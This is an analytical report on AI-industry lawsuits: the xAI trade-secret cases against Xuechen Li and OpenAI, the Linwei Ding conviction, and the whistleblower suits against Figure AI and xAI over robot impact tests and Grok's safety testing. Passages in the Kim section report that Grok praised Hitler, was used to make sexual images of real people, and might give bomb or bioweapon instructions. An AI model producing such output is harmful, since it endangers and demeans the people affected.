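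xAI alleged that on July 25 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account and took steps to hide it. That same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company stock. He resigned on July 28 and left on August 1. xAI discovered the copying on August 11, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from software "designed to detect and prevent data exfiltration." The software apparently recorded the transfer but did not prevent it. Li was due to start at OpenAI eight days after the discovery.

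xAI described Li's access as "restricted and controlled," but it also wrote that he had access to components across its entire technology stack. That may be hard to avoid for an early employee of a small company. It does mean that limits on access would have done little to stop him.

xAI's departure procedure seems to have depended on trust. On his last day Li signed a certificate stating that he had returned all company material. xAI wrote that it relied on the certificate and let him go without investigating further. Its lawyers had a reason to emphasize this, because they were also suing Li for fraud, and a fraud plaintiff has to show that it believed the lie. In making that argument, they put on record that xAI took an engineer with access to nearly everything at his word.

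The most damaging allegation is that Li confessed. According to xAI, he admitted in two meetings in mid-August, with his criminal defense lawyer present, that he had taken the files and covered his tracks, and he also gave xAI a handwritten statement. The statement probably exists, because lawyers would be taking an enormous risk by inventing it. But the complaint gives xAI's description of what Li admitted, and he may have admitted taking company files without admitting that they were trade secrets or that he meant to give them to OpenAI.

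### How the criminal inquiry limits the record on Li

Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order on September 2, 2025. Her finding that the evidence met the requirements for one was preliminary, and she did not find that Li stole anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that Lin would issue some kind of order.

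The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) is a draft that the judge modified and signed. A phrase such as "the xAI files uploaded to his Personal System" is therefore probably the wording of xAI's lawyers rather than the judge's.

Lin ordered Li to temporarily hand over his devices and passwords, answer written questions under oath within seven days and sit for a deposition within ten. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. In an ordinary case, Li's sworn answers would soon have shown what he took and why.

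However, Li was also under criminal investigation, and his lawyer warned that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself. Lin gave Li one day to identify which parts he would refuse on Fifth Amendment grounds and set a schedule for arguments about whether to make him comply anyway. She noted that the bans on using xAI's information and working for its competitors did not seem to raise the same problem. It was therefore much easier for the court to restrict Li's future conduct than to find out what he had already done.

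Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit* quotes Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, who explained that if Li refused to answer questions in the civil case, xAI could ask the court to draw adverse inferences, or assume that his answers would have hurt him. If he did answer, prosecutors could use what he said. Levandowski faced the same choice in Waymo v. Uber and stayed silent.

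Readers should be more reluctant than a civil court to hold silence against someone, because a competent lawyer would probably advise even an innocent client under FBI investigation to stay silent. As a result, the person who knows most about the copying may never explain it publicly unless prosecutors bring a case. Tishler pointed out that a successful prosecution would give xAI "a government-backed record that its trade secrets were stolen," and that the main question would then be what OpenAI knew and when.

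### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI did not wait for a prosecution. On September 24, 2025, it sued OpenAI itself, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. It alleged that OpenAI had recruited them to get its source code and its knowledge of running data centers.

The accusations against the eight varied widely. xAI alleged that Li copied source code, and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, transferred source code to a personal laptop and later deleted it. It accused a senior finance executive of leaving as part of a "corrupt bargain," but according to OpenAI it did not allege that he took any files. OpenAI said that xAI named several others without accusing them of any wrongdoing.

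xAI relied heavily on the actions of a recruiter, Tifa Chen, to connect OpenAI to the copying. On July 24, the day before Li allegedly copied the files, Chen sent him a message about a link on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. xAI alleged "on information and belief" that the link led to a cloud storage location. Lawyers use that phrase for things they suspect but do not know firsthand, so what follows it in a complaint is best read as a theory.

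In its answer of October 2, OpenAI (2025) admitted that the link led to a cloud folder but said that the folder held standard recruiting documents, such as information about benefits, and that Li had no permission to upload to it. OpenAI has the better evidence on this point because it reproduced the recruiting emails. It chose which emails to include, but it also said that xAI had access to Li's email, in which case xAI could have exposed any important omission.

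A defendant that says it lacks the knowledge to admit or deny an allegation is treated as having denied it. Elsewhere in its answer, OpenAI gave this response to most of the allegations about what Li and Fraiture had done while they worked at xAI. OpenAI said only that it did not know whether Li had copied source code, though a news report might say that it "denied" this.

OpenAI denied that Li gave it a presentation on July 13 containing xAI's confidential information, saying that no such presentation took place. It also said that Li never transferred source code to OpenAI or told anyone there that he had downloaded any.

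OpenAI's admissions are mostly about recruiting. OpenAI was in contact with both engineers in July, and Chen and Fraiture sometimes communicated over Signal. OpenAI sent Li an offer on July 28, three days after the alleged copying, and later revoked it. Fraiture received an offer on July 29 and started work on September 2. These dates are consistent with xAI's theory that OpenAI was recruiting Li when he copied the files, but equally consistent with the possibility that he decided on his own to take something to a new job.

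OpenAI also attacked xAI's security, as trade secret defendants usually do. It said that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on personal devices for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to people who had left the company and were trying to leave the channels. OpenAI had hired several people who would know, but its lawyers made the claim in a pleading, and no witness had sworn to it. OpenAI's description of its own safeguards was also unsworn. It said that it requires new hires to agree not to bring in confidential information from former employers. This is another signed promise, and OpenAI did not indicate in its answer whether anyone checks that it is kept.

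### Two dismissals and a refused pause

Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026. The Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her as writing, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. She added that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees," but it had not sued them in this case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had pointed to eight people who changed jobs, rather than to misconduct by OpenAI.

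Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked instead for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused on March 9. She said xAI should have investigated the facts sufficiently before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI filed a new complaint in March, this time concentrating on how OpenAI had recruited Li. On June 15 Lin dismissed that one too, without permission to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI had portrayed "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking Li about past projects and working out where he would fit best, as efforts to induce theft. Lin worried that accepting this would expose employers to lawsuits whenever they asked candidates about earlier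 work. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

xAI was in a difficult position. If OpenAI had encouraged Li to take code, much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's own messages, and xAI could not expect to see those without a complaint that survived a motion to dismiss. The rule exists for a good reason, since otherwise any company could search a competitor's files by accusing it of something. But it means that the public learned almost nothing from inside OpenAI. Waymo had a similar suspicion about Uber, but its case survived, and outsiders eventually read the texts between Kalanick and Levandowski.

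The dismissals are some evidence in OpenAI's favor. xAI said it had examined at least some of the information on Li's personal devices before it sued OpenAI, and it then had two attempts to describe what OpenAI did wrong. If the devices had held a message from OpenAI asking for code, xAI would surely have quoted it. This evidence is limited, because xAI also said that Li had withheld the password to the account that mattered most. The dismissals do not establish that no xAI code reached OpenAI, and they do not clear Li, since Lin did not decide whether he took anything.

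### What a jury tested in the Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains AI models. In the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a grand jury charged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022, while secretly working with one Chinese startup and then founding another.

The indictment also describes Google's security more specifically than xAI described its own. Google logged file transfers, restricted sensitive material to employees whose jobs involved it, and limited network access for staff traveling to China. It also compared badge swipes with the locations of network logins to flag employees who seemed to be in two places at once. Ding got around some of these controls by asking a colleague to scan his badge while Ding was in China. A Google security manager testified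 that Ding had also copied material in a way that evaded the company's monitoring, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Google caught Ding uploading more files in December 2023. When an investigator questioned him on December 8, Ding said he only wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed an affidavit saying that he had deleted everything. According to the indictment, Google did not yet know about more than 1,000 files that he had uploaded earlier. It searched his past network activity only after learning, on about December 29, that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. By then 19 months had passed since the first upload. The relevant logs already existed when Google, like xAI, accepted a signed statement.

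At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to be trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). One lawyer said of Google's labels, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Another had told the jury in her opening statement that Google had marked a picture of a cartoon as confidential, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

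The 160,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the indictment's description of access to the trade secrets as limited to "a subset of employees." The figure comes from a lawyer's closing argument, which is not evidence, but the lawyer made that argument after more than two weeks of testimony, and prosecutors had the chance to dispute it. Without the trial, the public would have had only the indictment's account of who had access.

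On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). To convict him of theft, the jurors had to accept that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. They could have done so without rejecting the defense's description of those measures, because Google could have met the legal standard even if most of its employees could open many of the files.

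On June 29, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). But on August 20 he threw out all seven convictions for economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The espionage convictions no longer stand, but they still appear in the Department of Justice's January press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of*, in which the FBI celebrated the first conviction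 ever on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding is appealing.

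### Why companies file these suits

The simplest explanation is that people do take files. Zoox and Cao partly admitted it, a jury convicted Ding, and xAI says it has Li's handwritten confession. A company that finds its source code in a former employee's personal account has reason to go to court quickly, because a judge can order the person to hand over devices and stop work.

OpenAI offered a different explanation for xAI's suit, saying that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent" and had sued to frighten employees who might leave. California law mostly bars contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a trade secret suit is one of the few legal threats a company there can make against someone who wants to go. The threat can work even if the suit fails, because an engineer who sees a former colleague named in a complaint, even without a specific accusation, may decide that a new job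 isn't worth the trouble.

A company might also sue to damage a competitor. OpenAI described the case as part of a campaign of harassment by Musk, who had already filed several other lawsuits against it. It also pointed out that xAI had not asked for an emergency order against OpenAI, despite claiming imminent danger, and that before suing, xAI had ignored requests from OpenAI's lawyers to say what information was missing. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of Musk's motives. But xAI did ask for an emergency order against Li, and its decision not to seek one against OpenAI casts some doubt on its claim that OpenAI was exploiting stolen code.

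A dispute can involve more than one of these motives. The suit against Li looks mostly like a response to a real loss. xAI described the stolen material only in general terms, but it gave dates, reported admissions, and demanded its data. The suit against OpenAI fits the other two explanations better, though a weak complaint does not prove a bad motive, and xAI may have believed that OpenAI was behind the copying.

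### Insiders, model weights and product safety

The insiders in these cases already had access to what they copied. Li and Ding were authorized to see confidential material for their jobs, and Levandowski could get onto the design server even though he had no ordinary need for it. Their employers kept records that later allowed investigators to reconstruct the copying in detail, but were much worse at noticing it as it happened. The departure procedures added little protection, since a person willing to steal files is presumably also willing to sign a false statement about them.

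This matters for model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. xAI listed weights first among the trade secrets it protects, but the measures it described were general ones, such as employee training and disk encryption, that would not stop an employee who already had access. Companies may guard weights much more closely than documents and code, and weights are very large files, which should make copying them easier to notice. The public accusations in these cases concern source code, hardware designs and business documents, so they are only indirect evidence of how well companies protect weights.

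These lawsuits are also a skewed sample. A company cannot sue over a theft it never noticed, and it has little reason to sue if its systems blocked the copying immediately. The suits therefore mostly involve cases in which a company failed to prevent the copying but had logs of it. They don't show how often insiders take files, or whether xAI's security is worse than that of a competitor that has never sued anyone.

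The case files contain almost nothing about whether the products are safe. A trade secret plaintiff has to show that its technology is valuable and secret, which it can do without disclosing any test results. In its complaint against Li, xAI calls Grok one of the most advanced AI systems in the world. The clearest reference to problems with Grok's output comes from OpenAI, which mentioned the chatbot's antisemitic posts from the summer of 2025 while arguing that xAI's employees had their own reasons to leave. OpenAI relied on newspaper reports for this and offered no evidence about how xAI had tested Grok.

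## Lawsuits by safety staff who say they were fired for raising concerns

Retaliation suits put much more about product safety on the public record than trade secret suits do, because they center on the employee's warning. Two recent complaints describe safety work at AI companies in some detail. Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok's safety, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026.

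Nearly everything the public knows about the two cases comes from the plaintiffs' side, and nobody has tested it. Figure gave reporters a short denial. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Kim's suit.

### What Gruendel says he found at Figure

Figure is developing general-purpose robots for factories, warehouses and eventually homes. Gruendel sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on November 21, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He had worked on safety at Amazon before joining Figure in October 2024.

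Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes." The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved Gruendel's safety roadmap but told him they disliked written product requirements. That would be a serious obstacle for a safety engineer, since testers need written requirements to test a product against. Later, a vice president allegedly told him that staff would not follow his safety rules because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it."

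If Figure really had no system for reporting incidents, discovery may turn up few records of them. Gruendel says he created an anonymous survey for workers to report injuries and near misses, but some of them came to him directly instead (Landymore, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*). Much of the evidence about near misses would then have to come from those workers' testimony.

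### What the impact tests measured

In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain." He calculated that the force was more than twice what is needed to fracture an adult's skull.

ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, limits contact force and pressure according to the threshold at which a person begins to feel pain. Pascal's *The Perils of Accelerationism* reports that Gruendel apparently used this specification, but ChatGPT wrote that summary of the complaint and it may contain mistakes. The limits differ between a brief blow and a squeeze that traps part of the body, and the pain threshold also depends on the size and shape of the contact surface. "Twenty times" could therefore describe quite different forces,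 depending on which limit Gruendel chose.

He put the blow at 20 times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull, which implies a fracture force of less than 10 times the pain threshold. An expert with his figures could judge whether that is reasonable and could also repeat the test. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes a prototype device that measures the force of a robot's collision by imitating how different parts of the body yield under force.

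Even if the numbers are right, they measure how badly the robot could hurt someone, not how likely it is to do so. Many factory machines could kill a person, so factories keep people away from them. Gruendel's other allegations, about who was near the robots, are therefore important. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) reports Gruendel's claims that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and that a robot once came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Figure was also planning to sell robots for homes, where they can't be fenced off.

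In the best-known incident, a robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. Robotics and Automation News (2025) gives the depth as three quarters of an inch and cites Futurism, but Landymore's article on that site gives a quarter of an inch.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, also includes the allegations in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), makes clear that they come from a lawsuit, but an AI system wrote the summary. An accident count that treated every entry in such a database as an accident would include this accusation.

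### The roadmap that investors saw

Gruendel alleges that Figure showed his safety plan to two potential investors, that the plan helped persuade them to invest, and that Edelberg then "gutted" it. He says he warned executives that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent." Kalil writes that Gruendel accuses the executives of defrauding investors, but the words Gizmodo quotes are weaker because they are about how the change might look.

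Press accounts also disagree about when this happened. Landymore puts it before the July impact tests. *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could* (Ngo, 2025) puts it in September, when Figure closed its funding round. Gruendel lost his job on September 2, so he had little time that month to argue against the change from inside the company. The earlier date seems more likely, or else the round closed some time before Figure announced it.

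Figure has a much bigger problem if it cut the plan while investors were still relying on it and did not tell them than if it revised the plan after they had invested. Companies often change product plans, and the investors may have known about this change. Figure's dated drafts and the documents it gave investors should settle most of the questions about when the plan changed and what investors knew, without anyone having to infer what Edelberg was thinking.

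### The July praise and the September firing

Gruendel says that the day after the impact test, a vice president told him he was getting a $10,000 annual raise and praised his "continued growth and impact at Figure." Kalil dates this review to July 29. Gruendel then sent Adcock a Slack message warning that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans." He says Adcock did not reply. He also told Edelberg that Figure needed to move staff away from the robots immediately.

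In August he pushed for a reliable emergency stop button. Figure allegedly cooperated at first and then dropped the effort to certify one. He also found that Figure had removed another safety feature because, he says, Edelberg "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it. By then, his safety meetings with Adcock had gone from weekly to quarterly.

Figure fired Gruendel five weeks after the review. He says the vice president who had praised him delivered the news and cited a "change in business direction." A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired him "for poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court.

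Those are two different explanations, and Gruendel's lawyers will presumably argue that an employer with an honest reason does not need a second one. The change isn't decisive, because managers often give a vague, polite reason when they fire someone, and a company may become blunt only once the person sues. The review is harder for Figure to explain. If Gruendel was performing badly, either his performance collapsed within five weeks or the vice president praised and rewarded someone the company was unhappy with. Either is possible, but Figure would need evidence from the time to make it convincing.

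The review is limited as evidence for Gruendel because it arrived only a day after the test, and the vice president may have written it before anyone had seen the results. It suggests that Figure was happy with Gruendel's earlier work, including his warnings, but does not show what changed in August.

Figure's lawyers can point to a LinkedIn post from June 30, 2025, in which Gruendel wrote that Figure's "safety-forward approach to product development consistently prioritizes the highest risks." By his own account, he had been worried about the company's safety practices for months. The post hurts his credibility a little, but it was about the robot's battery, and employees do not usually criticize their employer on LinkedIn. It also has no bearing on how hard the robot hits.

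The timing of the firing also helps Gruendel legally. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, explains that he relies on sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of California's Labor Code and on a common-law claim for wrongful termination. Section 98.6 protects workers who complain internally about working conditions. If an employer fires a worker within 90 days of the complaint, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. Gruendel gave his most detailed warnings only days before he lost his job.

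### What Kim says he asked xAI to test

Kim's law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his allegations in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in state court in Santa Clara County on June 9. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built software that its researchers used to collect training data and evaluate models. xAI promoted him in December 2024, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba.

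Kim says he complained that month that xAI was devoting too few people and resources to safety. In January 2025 he warned Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed to a research leader that xAI run stronger evaluations of biological risk and train Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

He and Hendrycks also began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. He says he confirmed that the latest model systematically discriminated against some groups because of how xAI had trained it. In August 2025 he sent a written report on this to xAI's legal department, and Ba received a copy.

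Kim alleges that Ba was openly hostile to this work, said that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway," and opposed adding guardrails to Grok 4 before its July release.

Kim's complaint contains far fewer measurements than Gruendel's. His lawyers do not specify which biological evaluations xAI had already run, how Grok performed on them, which racial groups Grok supposedly favored, or by how much. Ba's most striking remarks were apparently spoken, and the lawyers quote no email or message in which he repeated them.

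They do point to later scandals as proof that Kim was right. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and months after Kim left, users produced sexual images of real people with it. The first episode is somewhat related to Kim's warnings about bias. His lawyers argue that xAI tried to correct a supposed bias with clumsy instructions rather than better training, while xAI blamed bad code. The images are less related to his warnings. He had complained about safety resources after xAI released an image generator, but the specific risks he says he raised were weapons and discrimination.

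### Musk's alleged directives

Kim's complaint portrays Musk as being on the plaintiff's side, which is unusual for a suit against one of his companies. Kim says Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored this.

His most serious example concerns Grok Code 1, a model for programming. In August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply, Ba allegedly misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid testing that EU law required. He supposedly indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one, and Musk supposedly had to intervene. The lawyers do not identify the legal requirement, the person Ba allegedly misled or how Kim knew about it. European regulators could presumably ask xAI for the paperwork, so this is one of the easier allegations to check.

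Kim also describes a meeting on Friday, September 12, in which Musk allegedly said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and Ba could not. Kim's account of what Ba said is secondhand, but Musk could confirm or deny it under oath, so inventing the conversation would be a big risk for Kim.

Kim's lawyers are not entirely consistent in portraying Musk as responsible and Ba as reckless, though. They also write that Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke," so Musk may have had a role in the instructions the lawyers blame for the Hitler episode. They do not quote any written directive from Musk about safety testing. On the night Ba fired him, Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back, and he says Musk never answered.

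### How Ba fired Kim

Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to xAI's leaders in or around the week of September 15. That Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out" and that they should go their separate ways.

Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call and then fired Hendrycks. Later that night, Hendrycks called Kim and said that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the firing when Hendrycks argued with him.

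Kim's lawyers write at the start of the complaint that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" at the meeting, but their detailed account of the meeting doesn't describe any accusations. The lawyers may be saving them for discovery. The accusations matter because they could contain xAI's defense.

The date suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Ba may have wanted to stop the presentation, or he may have thought the project was poor and decided to end it before it took up the leadership's time. Kim had also already briefed Musk and the head of xAI's legal department, so the leadership would not have been hearing his findings for the first time.

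### What documents and measurements could settle

Many of the allegations in both cases do not depend on anyone's motive, so an outsider with access to the companies' records could check them even if neither case reached a jury.

| Allegation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Figure 02 hit hard enough to fracture a skull | The July test data, or a repeat of the test |
| A robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee | The door, the robot's movement logs and the employee's testimony |
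| Figure weakened its safety plan after investors saw it | Dated versions of the plan and the documents that investors received |
| Figure dropped certification of the emergency stop | Project records and correspondence with the certifier |
| Grok treated racial groups differently | Kim's August report, and the same tests on the same version of the model |
| Ba misrepresented Grok Code 1 to avoid EU testing | What xAI wrote about the model, and Ba's and Musk's messages |
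| Ba had Kim's report before he fired him | Email and file access records |

The reasons for the two firings are much harder to establish. A jury would have to infer them from the timing of the firings, what the executives wrote to each other, and how Figure and xAI treated other employees who did similar work or raised similar concerns. Kim says most of xAI's safety team left after he did. Testimony from those former employees could help, though people leave xAI for many reasons.

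A jury could find that Figure fired Gruendel for complaining, even if he got the physics wrong. It could also find that his measurements were accurate but Figure fired him for another reason. Figure would win in that case, but the finding would be more alarming about the robots' safety than the first one.

To win under section 1102.5, Kim must also have reasonably believed that he was reporting a violation of the law, which is a difficulty because many of his complaints were that xAI did too little safety work. His lawyers cite a federal statute on distributing information about weapons, but it applies when the distributor knows that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime. They also cite a section of California's Government Code that says no one "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, which reads more like a statement of policy than a rule that a company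 can break. Their theory that xAI misled consumers about Grok's safety and fairness looks more conventional.

### What each side stands to gain

Both plaintiffs want money, including punitive damages. Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, and that equity may be worth a great deal. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and by June was preparing a share offering that it expected to raise about $75 billion, according to the Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026).

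Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned share offering. He had lost his job almost nine months earlier, and his lawyers do not explain why they filed that week, though their complaint mentions the offering. The obvious explanation is that they wanted publicity and leverage, since a company about to sell shares has good reason to settle a lawsuit. But people deciding whether to buy those shares also had good reason to want to know about the allegations.

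A week before the suit, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, announced Kim as its new president. The suit draws attention to those risks. Hendrycks, who would be Kim's most important witness, co-founded the center, so a jury might reasonably see his testimony as less independent than that of a former colleague with no connection to Kim's current job. But Hendrycks was an adviser to xAI when he objected to the firing, and Kim's new job is what one would expect if he cared about safety all along.

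The companies' incentives are at least as strong. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, 15 times its valuation in early 2024. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* lists Intel Capital, Nvidia and Salesforce among the investors in that round. Figure wants to ship more than 100,000 robots within four years. If it admitted that its robots endangered employees, it could expect questions from regulators, customers and the investors who saw the safety plan. xAI was trying to catch up with larger competitors, and any admission about EU testing could cost it money in Europe.

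California law also gives employers a reason to call a fired employee a poor performer, because they can win by proving that they would have fired the person anyway. Companies make this claim whether or not it is true, so the claim by itself is almost no evidence of poor performance.

Both sides have so much at stake that their motives do little to show who is right. Details that either side could easily disprove are more useful. Gruendel describes a test, a performance review and Slack messages that should all be on Figure's systems, so he would be foolish to invent them. His account of what he measured and whom he told is therefore probably close to accurate, though he may have misjudged what the measurements mean. Kim's August report and his meeting with Musk are similarly easy to check, but his descriptions of Ba's remarks and attitude depend more on whose memory a jury believes.

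### Suits against Amazon and Meta

Other technology workers have made similar claims. In April 2026 a former Amazon drone pilot and robotics operator sued the company in Washington state, claiming to have been fired for raising safety and regulatory concerns about a "clandestine" program that used drones to train AI (Adlin, 2026, *Amazon Fired Drone Pilot Who Voiced Safety Issues, Suit Says*). Aviation is heavily regulated, so this plaintiff may find it easier than Kim did to identify a specific rule that Amazon might have broken.

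Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. His case concerns data protection rather than AI safety, but like the other plaintiffs, he alleged that his employer retaliated against him for raising concerns. He said that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that he had reported this to senior executives. Meta denied the allegations and said that he had performed poorly. It also pointed out that the federal agency that first reviewed his retaliation complaint had dismissed it.

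Baig relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That law mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, so Gruendel could not easily have used it for his warning about Figure's investors.

### Which laws protect AI safety staff

Gruendel and Kim both lost their jobs in September 2025, before SB 53's protection for AI safety staff took effect, and both sued under general employment law. None of Kim's five claims relies on that protection, so his case will not show how courts interpret it.

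It would have applied to part of his case. xAI very likely counts as a frontier developer, and Kim had moved to its safety team full-time in July 2025. His warnings about biological weapons concern the kind of catastrophic risk the section covers, and he would not have needed to connect them to a violation of another law. His report on racial bias would probably not qualify.

Gruendel would get little help from it. Figure is probably not a frontier developer, and the risk of a robot fracturing one person's skull falls far short of the section's definition of catastrophic risk. General whistleblower and workplace safety laws remain more useful to engineers who work on robots or self-driving cars.

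SB 53 may also improve the evidence in future cases. It requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously within the company, and to send those who report monthly updates on the company's response. Someone in Kim's position would then have dated records of the warning and the response, and would rely less on remembered conversations.

The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The extension applies from August 2026, a year after the alleged incident with Grok Code 1. It could protect someone at a European office who reported a similar attempt to avoid testing, but an engineer in Palo Alto probably could not use it to challenge a firing.

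Congress had not passed a comparable protection when the two men lost their jobs, though Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. It would also cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and would stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep these claims out of court.

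## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety reviews in Musk v. Altman

Musk v. Altman concerned a charity's purpose rather than trade secrets or employment, but former OpenAI employees and directors had to answer questions under oath about how the company handled safety. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles.

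Safety was relevant to the case because Musk's lawyers could use evidence of careless safety reviews to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its stated mission of building advanced AI safely and for everyone's benefit. A magistrate judge had also ruled that the board's firing of Altman in November 2023 was relevant. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 1, 2025, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, relied on that ruling to question Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped remove Altman, about how the board reached its decision. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the ruling covered only the firing itself.

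Much of the testimony about safety reviews came out while lawyers were asking why the board fired Altman. The directors said they had stopped trusting him, so the lawyers wanted to know whether he had told the truth about a review. The lawyers had much less reason to ask what the reviewers tested and found, or whether the reviewers had ever stopped a release.

The public had unusually good access to this evidence. Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever and several former directors, according to a report from The Verge that techyes reposted. The court also announced live audio from May 4 (*Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026), so anyone could listen to the second and third weeks, when most of the witnesses on safety appeared.

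### What the directors said they were told

Jurors watched video testimony from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the board that fired Altman and left it after he returned. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that the board had "no one single cause" for its decision to fire him. She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight.

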